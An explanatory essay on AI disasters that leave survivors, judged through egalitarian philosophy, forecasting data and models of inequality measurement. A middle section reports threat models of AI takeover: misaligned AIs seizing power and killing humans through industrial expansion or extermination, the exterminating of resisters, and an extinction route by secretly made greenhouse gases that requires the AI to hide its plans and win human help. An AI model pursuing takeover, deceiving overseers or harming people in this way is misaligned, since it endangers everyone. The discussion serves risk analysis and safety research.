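# Unequal survival and inequality after AI disasters that stop short of extinction

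## What is a non-extinction AI disaster, and why would egalitarians care about it?

A non-extinction AI disaster is one that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes possible, and that kills a large share of humanity or strips most people of power but leaves human survivors. Philosophers who write about catastrophe have mostly focused on extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing. Egalitarians, who object to inequality between people, may have a separate reason to fear a disaster with survivors. The survivors may be those who were already rich, well placed or well equipped, and the hierarchy that saved them may persist among their descendants.

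### Parfit's three outcomes and a change to the second

Discussion of the subject usually starts from a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he held that the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the last 1% of deaths would prevent nearly all of the history humanity could have. A disaster's severity, q, is the share of people alive at the time whom it kills, so the three outcomes have q = 0, q = 0.99 and q = 1. With about 8 billion people alive, the second would leave about 80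 million survivors.

Parfit thought that two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction prevents. Others care little about total happiness but a great deal about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, including progress towards "a wholly just world-wide community". They would see extinction as terrible because the highest achievements lie ahead.

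Parfit did not say who the 80 million survivors would be. Saray Ayala-López, a philosopher at Sacramento State, took up that question in *Extinction or unfair survival of a few?* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Dance of Reason. Ayala-López takes Parfit's survivors to be a random sample, people who happened to be exploring a cave or diving when the bombs fell. The post imagines a second version in which 99% of people still die, but the survivors are people whose position in society gave them early warning and the means to secure a bunker or a shelter in space. The two versions are equally severe, but the second is a case of unequal survival, in which some groups have much better chances than others because of wealth, location or access to technology.

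Ayala-López's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A disaster that leaves a few survivors is at least as likely as extinction.
2. Survival would follow social advantage more than chance.
3. Survival on those terms is a grave wrong, or a grave evil.
4. Preventing it therefore deserves a priority comparable to that of preventing extinction.

The support for these steps is uneven. Ayala-López defends the claim about likelihood only by citing a lack of evidence against it, and forecasters disagree widely about the odds. Ayala-López supports the claim about advantage by citing existing social inequality and the unequal harms of climate change, though one reader of the post replied that a forest people in the Amazon might well outlive a banker in Manhattan. The moral claim rests on an analogy. Killing everyone over fifty would be wrong even if it guaranteed everyone else's well-being, and likewise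 the survival of the species would not justify the unfair means of achieving it. Ayala-López concludes that societies should invest at least as much in remedying dangerous inequalities as in preventing extinction, and admits to worrying more about unequal survival than about extinction.

Even if the two outcomes are equally likely, they deserve equal priority only if they are also about equally bad and about equally preventable. Parfit's point was that they are not equally bad. The argument therefore depends mostly on its moral premise, which readers of the post challenged directly. In the over-fifty case, somebody kills people for the sake of others. In the changed version of the war, nobody uses the deaths of the 99% as a means, and a woman who saves her family because she heard the news early has done nothing wrong. Ayala-López answered that the fault lies in an unfair hierarchy serving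 as the criterion for survival, which is compatible with every survivor having behaved well. This is a fair answer, but it means giving up the analogy with killing, and it doesn't explain what kind of badness a state of affairs has when no one in particular has acted badly. Another reader made the practical point that the best way to prevent unequal survival may be to prevent the catastrophe, in which case the two priorities would often lead to the same policies.

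The argument also considers only the moment of survival. Egalitarians can strengthen it by adding the premise that recovery would entrench the inequality. If the successor society, the social order under which survivors and their descendants live, soon became as equal as any other, the injustice would end within a generation or two, and the value of Parfit's billion years would far outweigh it. If the hierarchy reached lock-in, a state in which a social order can sustain itself for a very long time, the injustice would last as long as the order did. Parfit's second group would then have less reason to be glad that the 1% survived, since a just world community, one of the goods they hoped for, might never arrive. The premise is empirical and easy to doubt. A reader of the post pointed out that the survivors' mansions, yachts and banks would be gone, along with most of what gave them their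 advantage.

Ordinary people's moral judgements about a disaster depend partly on what comes after it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to a British sample, with 80% dead in place of 99%. Of the 213 people in the control group who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% dead to extinction was greater than the step from no disaster to 80% dead. The share was 50% among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those given a description of a future far better than the present. The study did not test a bad or unjust future, or make the survivors a privileged group, so it supports the egalitarian argument only indirectly. Most people also do not start from the view that extinction outranks everything else. When Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026),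 in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues, reducing extinction risk had an average rank of 5.3, well behind reducing poverty at 2.8 and improving healthcare at 2.6.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Writers on these risks use three overlapping terms. Extinction is the clearest, though it still has borderline cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, counts a catastrophe as an extinction threat if it would eliminate virtually all humans, in every environment they inhabit, and leave any remaining people unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A catastrophe that leaves a handful of survivors who die out within a lifetime therefore counts as extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that the event must be premature,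 because the species will end some day anyway.

A global catastrophe has no agreed definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of 10% of the world's population. The organisers of the forecasting contest described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* chose a stricter definition, an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Today that means more than 800 million deaths, and it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also set the threshold at about 10%, but they count people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment or mass surveillance can meet it. Counting deaths is more useful for questions about severity.

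An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Extinction is the standard example, but Greaves gives others that leave people alive. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never re-emerge. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery.

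Neither of the two broader terms, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe, contains the other. A war that kills 99% of humanity is a global catastrophe, but it may not be an existential one if humanity fully recovers. A dictatorship that takes power without killing anyone and never falls is an existential catastrophe. Greaves also points out that defining existential catastrophe by the value actually lost has an awkward consequence, which is that people who have just lived through a totalitarian takeover cannot know whether it was existential, since the regime might turn out to be short-lived. Whether a disaster with survivors is existential depends on the society that follows, so it cannot be determined from the death toll alone.

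### Five kinds of disaster

AI could contribute to a disaster with survivors in several ways, and for present purposes five are worth separating.

An AI-assisted pandemic would start from a pathogen that someone designed or improved with a model's help. Grey and Segerie stress that such help might let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews two ways the pandemic could unfold. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease also shuts down food, water, power and policing. The other is a "stealth" pandemic, which infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill.

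AI could set off or worsen a war by making attacks more powerful or by contributing to escalation between armed states. The worst case is nuclear war. One modelling team cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill over 5 billion people (q of about 0.6) through crop failure and famine, while a rival team expects less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

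Infrastructure could fail because attackers use AI-written malware against it, or because faults cascade through systems that depend on one another. Most of the deaths would probably come afterwards, because cities quickly become uninhabitable when they lose power and their food supply.

An AI takeover, in which systems with their own goals gain control of the world, could leave some or all people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects large fractions of humanity to die but thinks extinction is unlikely, whereas John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible takeover in which nobody dies and people stay numerous and even prosperous, but permanently lose their influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it.

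Finally, a few humans could use AI to seize power. Grey and Segerie describe an authoritarian government using surveillance to control hundreds of millions of people and, at the extreme, a totalitarian regime that no one can remove. The hierarchy itself would be the disaster, whether or not people died.

Real cases would mix these. A pandemic might give a faction its chance to take over, and a power grid failure might start a war. Some disasters would also be slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts sudden takeovers with gradual scenarios, in which people hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit and the institutions that might have resisted wear away, so the disaster has no single date. Survival may also be temporary. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minority of humanity accepts two AI systems as its government,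 a world war follows, and the survivors lead pleasant lives under AI control until the systems no longer need them and exterminate them. Employees of the company that built the robots are among those who side with the machines early, because they understand what the technology can do. The story is fiction, but such knowledge might also give some people an advantage in a real disaster.

### What egalitarians object to

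Egalitarians disagree about why inequality matters, and their reasons lead to different verdicts on a disaster. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, supplies an example that separates the main views. He imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other's existence, and compares two states it could be in:

- Half the people at 100, half at 200.
- Everyone at 145.

The numbers measure how well people's lives go, and each extra unit benefits anyone who receives it equally. The unequal state has the higher average, 150 against 145, so a utilitarian, who considers only the sum, prefers it.

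Telic egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. On this view, the gap between 100 and 200 counts against the unequal state even though nobody knows about it or caused it, and it may outweigh the five-point loss in average welfare. Most telic egalitarians care about both welfare and equality, so they have to weigh the two against each other, and Parfit doubts that they can do this precisely.

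Deontic egalitarianism is the view that inequality is objectionable when it results from unjust treatment, and is not bad in itself. In the divided world no one has treated anyone unjustly, so a deontic egalitarian has no complaint. Some readers asked Ayala-López who exactly acts wrongly when the privileged survive, which is the deontic question. It has a better answer for AI disasters than for asteroids, because people decide which systems to build, who gets warnings and who gets protection. Since people could have changed the resulting distribution, it is open to a charge of injustice that would not apply to an unalterable one.

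Relational egalitarianism holds that equality is about people standing as equals, without domination or fixed ranks. *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (O'Neill 2008) sets out much of this view and argues that the most plausible egalitarian views are neither telic nor deontic in Parfit's sense. O'Neill collects the reasons other philosophers have given for thinking inequality bad: it marks some people as inferiors, puts some in the power of others, weakens self-respect, breeds servility and spoils fraternal relations. He holds that these reasons together describe how people should live as equals. The relational complaint does not arise in Parfit's world, because its two halves have no relations, but it arises once they are in the same place. If the people at 200 own the shelters, the seed stocks and the working machines, and the people at 100 depend on them for food, a relational egalitarian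 has a great deal to object to, even though the numbers are unchanged.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compares being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Prioritarianism is not strictly a belief in equality, though it often supports the same policies. A move from the unequal state to the equal one gives 45 units to each person in the poorer half and takes 55 from each person in the richer half. A prioritarian favours the move if a unit gained by the poorer half matters, on average, more than 55/45 (about 1.2) times as much as a unit lost by the richer half.

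### Levelling down, and the reverse

Parfit uses a disaster to illustrate what he calls the levelling down objection to telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose that in a natural disaster the better off lose all their extra resources and become as badly off as everybody else. Nobody gains, but the inequality has gone, and if inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better. Many people find that absurd. Most telic egalitarians agree that the disaster is bad on the whole, so the critic has to deny that it is good in any way.

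Some philosophers accept the implication. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he denies that it would be better to blind everybody, because equality is not the only thing that matters. Parfit also describes moderates, who hold that a gain which harms nobody always outweighs the inequality it creates. They therefore prefer half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100. They may still think that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, although the unequal outcome has a much higher total. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive. Deontic egalitarians and prioritarians avoid it because neither group holds that inequality is bad in itself.

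The disasters considered here may widen inequality, whereas Parfit's removes it. In a world where half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200, his disaster brings everyone to 100. A different disaster, in which money buys shelter and medicine, might leave the poorer half at 20 and the richer half at 180. The average falls from 150 to 100 in both cases, so a utilitarian would judge them equally bad. A telic egalitarian would judge the second worse because it widens the gap from 100 to 160. A prioritarian would agree, because most of the loss falls on people who were already worse off. The levelling down objection doesn't apply to this judgement, since the second disaster reduces both equality and welfare and nobody has to call any part of it good. Inequality is harder to assess if the poorer half die, because everyone still alive would be at 180 and a measure that covers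 only the living would show no inequality.

The objection applies again when we compare the disaster with extinction. The 99% who die in Ayala-López's disaster also die in Parfit's last outcome, and the only immediate difference is that a privileged 1% survive in hers.

Preferring extinction to unequal survival would be levelling down in its most extreme form, because extinction is worse for the survivors and better for nobody. Moderate egalitarians would reject that preference. An egalitarian who worries more about unequal survival than about extinction therefore needs another reason. A disaster with survivors might be much more likely, or the society that follows might be so oppressive, and last so long, that the lives of the people born into it would count against the survival of its few founders.

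## How likely is an AI disaster that leaves survivors?

Public estimates of AI risk rarely separate extinction from disasters that leave survivors. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some of the best-known figures for "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe: around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton calls all such numbers gut feeling. To judge how likely a disaster is to leave survivors, we need forecasts of both outcomes from the same people, and few such forecasts exist.

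### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They worked in teams, went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could win prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts. Some outcomes won't be known until 2100, so on questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

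"Catastrophe" meant an event that met the 10% threshold given earlier, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for 2100. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, domain experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
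| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

Subtracting the probability of extinction from that of catastrophe gives the chance of an AI disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors. This is about 9% for the experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. Both groups therefore rate such a disaster at least three times as likely as extinction, which supports Ayala-López's first premise. But extinction makes up a far larger share of the AI risk than of the nuclear or biological risk.

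The subtraction is rough, because the difference between two medians isn't always the median of the individual differences. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 30%, and extinction at 3%, 0.5% and 25%, respectively. The medians are 12% and 3%, which differ by 9 points. But the gaps between each forecaster's two answers are 1, 11.5 and 5 points, so the median gap is 5. Readers can't calculate that gap from the published medians alone, because they can't tell which answers came from the same forecaster.

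Even an exact probability would cover outcomes ranging from 800 million deaths to the death of all but a few thousand people. It would also exclude every takeover or seizure of power that killed less than a tenth of humanity.

The sample has weaknesses too. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction risk is a prominent concern. One reader also pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the answer format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but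 nobody had tested that.

Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

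The institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects. It therefore doesn't follow that the experts were also right about the danger. The forecasters' conditional answers are better evidence that the old medians are too low. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Neither group gave a matching figure for catastrophe, so these answers don't show whether faster progress would change the proportion of disasters with survivors.

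### Later forecasts

To find out why the two camps disagreed, the institute had 11 sceptics from the tournament and 11 people worried about AI argue for eight weeks in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group ended with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and the sceptics ended at 0.12%. The worried group gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%.

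The sceptics therefore thought mass death about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, while the worried group thought it only 1.6 times as likely. The groups disagreed partly about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. But their forecasts for 60% of people dying were also far apart, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

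*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the newest comparable numbers, from a panel survey in May and June 2026. Using the same 10% threshold, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Some panellists doubted that a disaster would reach the threshold because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. The published highlights include no figure for extinction.

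One question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. By late 2025 the forecast was 30%, from 309 people. About a year earlier it had been 65%, compared with 8% for the same question about a biological catastrophe. Such a large change suggests that forecasters have little to base their answers on. A 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people, five times as many as would survive Parfit's 99% war. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), also on Metaculus, uses the tournament's threshold for extinction, and 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%.

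### Would a takeover kill everyone?

These forecasts combine disasters in which AI systems seize control with those in which people misuse or mishandle AI. Takeover deserves separate treatment because its death toll would depend largely on the AIs' goals.

In notes for Redwood Research that he describes as low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs, systems that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions, have taken effectively all power. If the AIs had no motive to keep humans alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere. He expects survivors because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival could be enough.

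The AIs might have picked up that preference in training. Other powerful beings, such as aliens the AIs later met, might also pay them to keep humans alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, rival AIs in an industrial race might be unable to afford one, and an AI with bigger projects might never get round to a trivial goal. He lowers the 20% to about 15% because some AIs might care considerably more. His estimates for each cause of death are:

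1. Industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.
2. AIs that positively want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing, add about an 8% chance of mass death, including a 4% chance of extinction.
3. The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, kills about 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Mass killing might help the AIs win or hold on to power, although they might also spare people to keep human allies.

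Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35) to the expected death toll. The expected total is about 50% of people.

Most of the optimism comes from Greenblatt's first step, an 85% chance that AIs would care at least slightly about humans. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers skilled enough to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. If that figure replaces the 85%, extinction becomes by far the most likely result. Slight concern might also save very little. Greenblatt allows that an AI might keep people in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere, in which case the AI would decide who lived, and people's money would not.

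Levin thinks an outcome between early human victory and extinction is unlikely. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep the death rate in a pandemic low, for example, but it can rise more than tenfold once they are overwhelmed. He compares the range of outcomes to that of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, because today's models tend to be in erratic or malicious states when they defy humans.

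His overall estimates for superintelligence are:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions
- 8% for the death of between 1% and 99% of humanity
- 63% for the death of less than 1%.

Levin calculates that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. This matches (29 + 4)/37, if takeover covers only the first two outcomes and the middle one kills half of humanity on average. The airliner comparison is the weakest part of his case, because passengers all suffer the same crash, while people live on every continent. His point about resistance is stronger, because an AI that saw survivors as a threat could keep hunting for them.

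The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further and expects that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The main argument against this view is that killing everyone would be physically difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes his team's search for a way AI could do it. Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. AI could probably help design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, but the pathogens would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The one method the team found that would leave no refuge was secretly manufacturing a few hundred megatons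 of extremely potent greenhouse gases.

Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the relevant physical systems, win human help and hide its plans, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that killing off a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, as past genocides show, and that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry.

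Vermeer's obstacles apply to an AI that is still struggling for control. They give little protection against one that has already won, because it could take its time finding isolated communities. But the Observatory's reply shows only that a victorious AI could kill everyone. Greenblatt and his critic disagree about whether it would want to, and no experiment has come close to settling that question.

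### Two peaks and the space between them

Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements over these numbers should change what anyone does, but they matter a good deal to the egalitarian argument. Unequal survival requires enough deaths for advantage to affect who lives, and enough survivors to form a society. The expected number of deaths is a poor guide to whether both conditions hold. A 50% chance that everybody dies and a 50% chance that nobody does gives the same expected toll as the certain death of half of humanity, but only the certain death of half can produce unequal survival.

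If Levin is right, outcomes at the first peak involve too few deaths for much selection, and those at the second leave almost no survivors among whom inequality could arise. He gives his middle category a probability of 8%, less than a third of what he gives extinction or near-extinction, whereas the tournament's median forecasts put disasters with survivors at several times the probability of extinction. Levin's figures would make Ayala-López's first premise false.

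This weakens the case only partly, for two reasons. First, a forecaster who shared Levin's view of takeover could still take the middle seriously, even though it looks small beside his high estimate for extinction. His 8% is close to the 9-point gap between the tournament experts' medians, although he counts disasters with far fewer deaths. Second, the lower peak may include permanent seizures of power that kill hardly anyone, and relational egalitarians would object to those whatever the death toll.

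### AI as an enemy and AI as a tool

Levin's reasons for expecting two peaks mostly assume an adversary that notices survivors and acts against them. When AI is a tool or a trigger, there is usually no such adversary, since viruses and power failures don't seek out survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a case for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail among widely dispersed populations living in different circumstances. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

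Partial survival is therefore the expected result of an AI-triggered nuclear war or an infrastructure collapse. It is also the most likely result of an AI-assisted pandemic, unless a deliberate campaign used several pathogens and pursued isolated groups. The tournament's figures are consistent with this, since extinction makes up only 1–2% of the nuclear and engineered-pathogen risk. Lesser harms probably follow the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and panellists most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

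Some people could survive a hostile AI's attempt at takeover if the attempt failed. Greenblatt notes that failed attempts might still kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that weaker AIs would have more reason to kill because they could be less sure of winning. People would still be in charge afterward, and wealth and location could affect who survived, much as they could in a war between states.

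If humans use AI to seize power, some people will almost certainly survive, because those who seize it intend to live and don't need to kill most of the population. The closest question put to the 2026 panel was about democratic decline. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Most authoritarian governments kill far less than a tenth of humanity and eventually fall, so only a small part of that 25% could count as a disaster on the scale considered here.

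## How do egalitarian theories judge a disaster that kills some and spares others?

A disaster that kills some people and spares others can look extremely unequal or perfectly equal, depending on whether the comparison includes the dead. Economists who measure poverty face the same choice. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that every commonly used measure of poverty falls when a poor person dies, even if poverty caused the death. If 20 of a town's 100 people are poor and a disaster kills 10 of the poor, the poverty rate drops from 20% to about 11%, although nobody has escaped poverty.

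Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) call this the "Mortality Paradox". They follow Kanbur and Mukherjee in keeping the prematurely dead in the figures and assigning them a fictitious income for the years they missed. Using data on old-age poverty in 11 European economies, they find that the effect of this correction depends partly on the income chosen.

Measures of inequality that cover only survivors leave out the gap between the living and the dead, so egalitarians have good reason to count everyone who was alive when the disaster began.

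### Whole lives or remaining years

Egalitarians must then decide which parts of people's lives to compare. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, asks whether they should compare complete lives, the parts of lives that happen at the same time, or corresponding stages, such as one generation's old age and another's. After a disaster, comparing complete lives can give the opposite answer from comparing only the years people had left. Suppose an 80-year-old dies in the disaster after a life worth 80 units of welfare, while a 20-year-old with 20 units so far survives but dies at 35 with a lifetime total of 30. The survivor is better off counting from the day of the disaster, with 10 units to none, but the 80-year-old is far better off over their complete lives, with 80 units to 30.

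The choice also determines whether a telic egalitarian can object to unequal survival in particular. Suppose half of a population has had 20 units of welfare so far, the other half has had 40, and everyone expects another 30. A disaster then kills half the population. The last column of the table shows inequality, measured as half the average gap between two people chosen at random.

| Who survives | Lifetime totals | Average | Half the average gap |
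|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no disaster) | 50 and 70 | 60 | 5 |
| The richer half | 20 and 70 | 45 | 12.5 |
| A random half | 20, 40, 50 and 70 | 45 | 10 |
| The poorer half | 40 and 50 | 45 | 2.5 |

All three disasters kill the same number of people and leave the same average. A telic egalitarian who compares whole lives will think the disaster is worst when the richer half survive. When the richer half die, whole-life inequality is lower than it would have been without a disaster, which invites the levelling down objection. Someone who compares only remaining years will find half the people at 0 and half at 30 in every case, and so will have no reason to prefer random survival to survival by privilege.

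### Inequality at different levels of severity

The effect of severity is easiest to calculate if we count only remaining years and assume that people were equal beforehand. Suppose everyone has h units of welfare to come. A share q lose all of it, and the rest keep h.

- Average welfare is (1 − q)h.
- Two random people differ only if one dies and the other lives, which has a probability of 2q(1 − q). The gap between them is then h, so half the average gap is q(1 − q)h.
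- The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is half the average gap divided by the average. Here it equals q.

A telic egalitarian who cares about both welfare and equality can start from the average and subtract half the average gap, multiplied by a weight λ that expresses how much equality matters:

W = (1 − q)h − λq(1 − q)h = (1 − q)(1 − λq)h

The following values assume that h = 100.

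| Severity q | Average | Gini coefficient | Half the average gap | W if λ = 0.5 | W if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.1 | 9 | 85.5 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient approaches 1 as q approaches 1. At q = 1, everyone has lost everything and is therefore equal, but the coefficient is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

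The two measures of inequality peak at different death tolls. Half the average gap is largest when half the people die, and it is equally small whether 1% or 99% die. The Gini coefficient keeps rising until only one person survives.

Temkin argues that conflicts like this one run through egalitarian thinking itself. He imagines three populations with the same gap between the better off and the worse off. In the first only a few people are worse off, in the next half are, and in the last nearly everyone is. Raising q produces the same sequence, and he finds egalitarian reasons for three different verdicts on it:

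- Inequality gets better and better, because at the start a few people bear the whole burden, like a small group that a tyrant has singled out.
- It gets worse and then better, because at both ends almost everyone is equal.
- It gets worse and worse, because more and more people are worse off than the fortunate.

Audiences asked to name the worst periods of inequality in history often choose medieval Europe, which people commonly picture as a few nobles living in luxury while many serfs struggled. A disaster that killed 99% of people would create a similar distribution, with a few survivors much better off than the many who died.

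Temkin assesses inequality by the complaints of those who are worse off, and the death toll at which inequality peaks depends on how we measure and combine those complaints. Suppose a fraction q of the population dies and each victim ends up worse off than a survivor by h. If a complaint is the amount by which someone falls below the average, each victim's complaint is (1 − q)h, which is largest when there are few victims. The sum of all complaints divided by the population is q(1 − q)h, which peaks when half the people die. If we give larger complaints extra weight, for instance by squaring each one before adding, the peak moves down to a third. If we instead measure complaints against the best-off person, the sum divided by the population is qh, which grows until only one person remains.

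*Measuring Inequality by Counting 'Complaints'* reports that most students' answers to a questionnaire fitted a combination of two of these ideas, measuring complaints as shortfalls from the average and giving extra weight to large ones. On that approach, inequality between the dead and the living is greatest when a minority dies, and it is far below its maximum in Parfit's war that kills 99% of people.

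λ determines whether unequal survival can rank below extinction, for which W = 0. When λ is 1 or less, (1 − q) and (1 − λq) are both positive for any q below 1, so a disaster with survivors always ranks above extinction. The margin can be tiny. At λ = 1 and q = 0.99, W is 0.01, compared with 100 before the disaster. When λ is 2, W is negative if only a minority survives, so extinction ranks higher.

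Few egalitarians would accept a weight that high. Once λ exceeds 1, giving the best-off person a little more can make the outcome worse overall even though it harms nobody, which Parfit's moderate egalitarians reject. But W covers only people alive at the time, so it leaves out the later generations whom extinction would prevent. It also assumes that the survivors' lives are worth living. If life in the successor society were so bad that h was negative, W would be below zero and extinction would rank higher, mainly because of the survivors' misery and only partly because of inequality.

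### Equal risks and equal outcomes

A war that spares a random 1% of people creates as much inequality in remaining years of life as one that spares a privileged 1%, but the random war spreads the risk equally. Everyone in it faces a 99% chance of death, whereas in the other war a few people with bunkers face almost no risk and the rest face near-certain death.

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, use a hurricane example to isolate equality of risk. The hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with 50 residents. The government can spend its whole emergency budget on one city, which makes that city safe, or divide the budget between them. The probability that 50 people will die is the same either way. Dividing the money gives all 100 residents the same risk, while protecting one city leaves residents of the other with twice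 that risk. They judge the division fairer. Someone who considered only results would rank the policies equally, because each ends with either one city destroyed or none.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi makes it hard for egalitarians to respect both prospects and results. Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains that anyone who adds a preference for equality must give up either a standard requirement of rational choice under risk or the Pareto principle, under which an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Those who care about equality of risk keep the Pareto principle, while those who care about equality of outcome keep the rationality requirement. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, find more ways to respect both prospects and results when the only possible outcomes are life and death.

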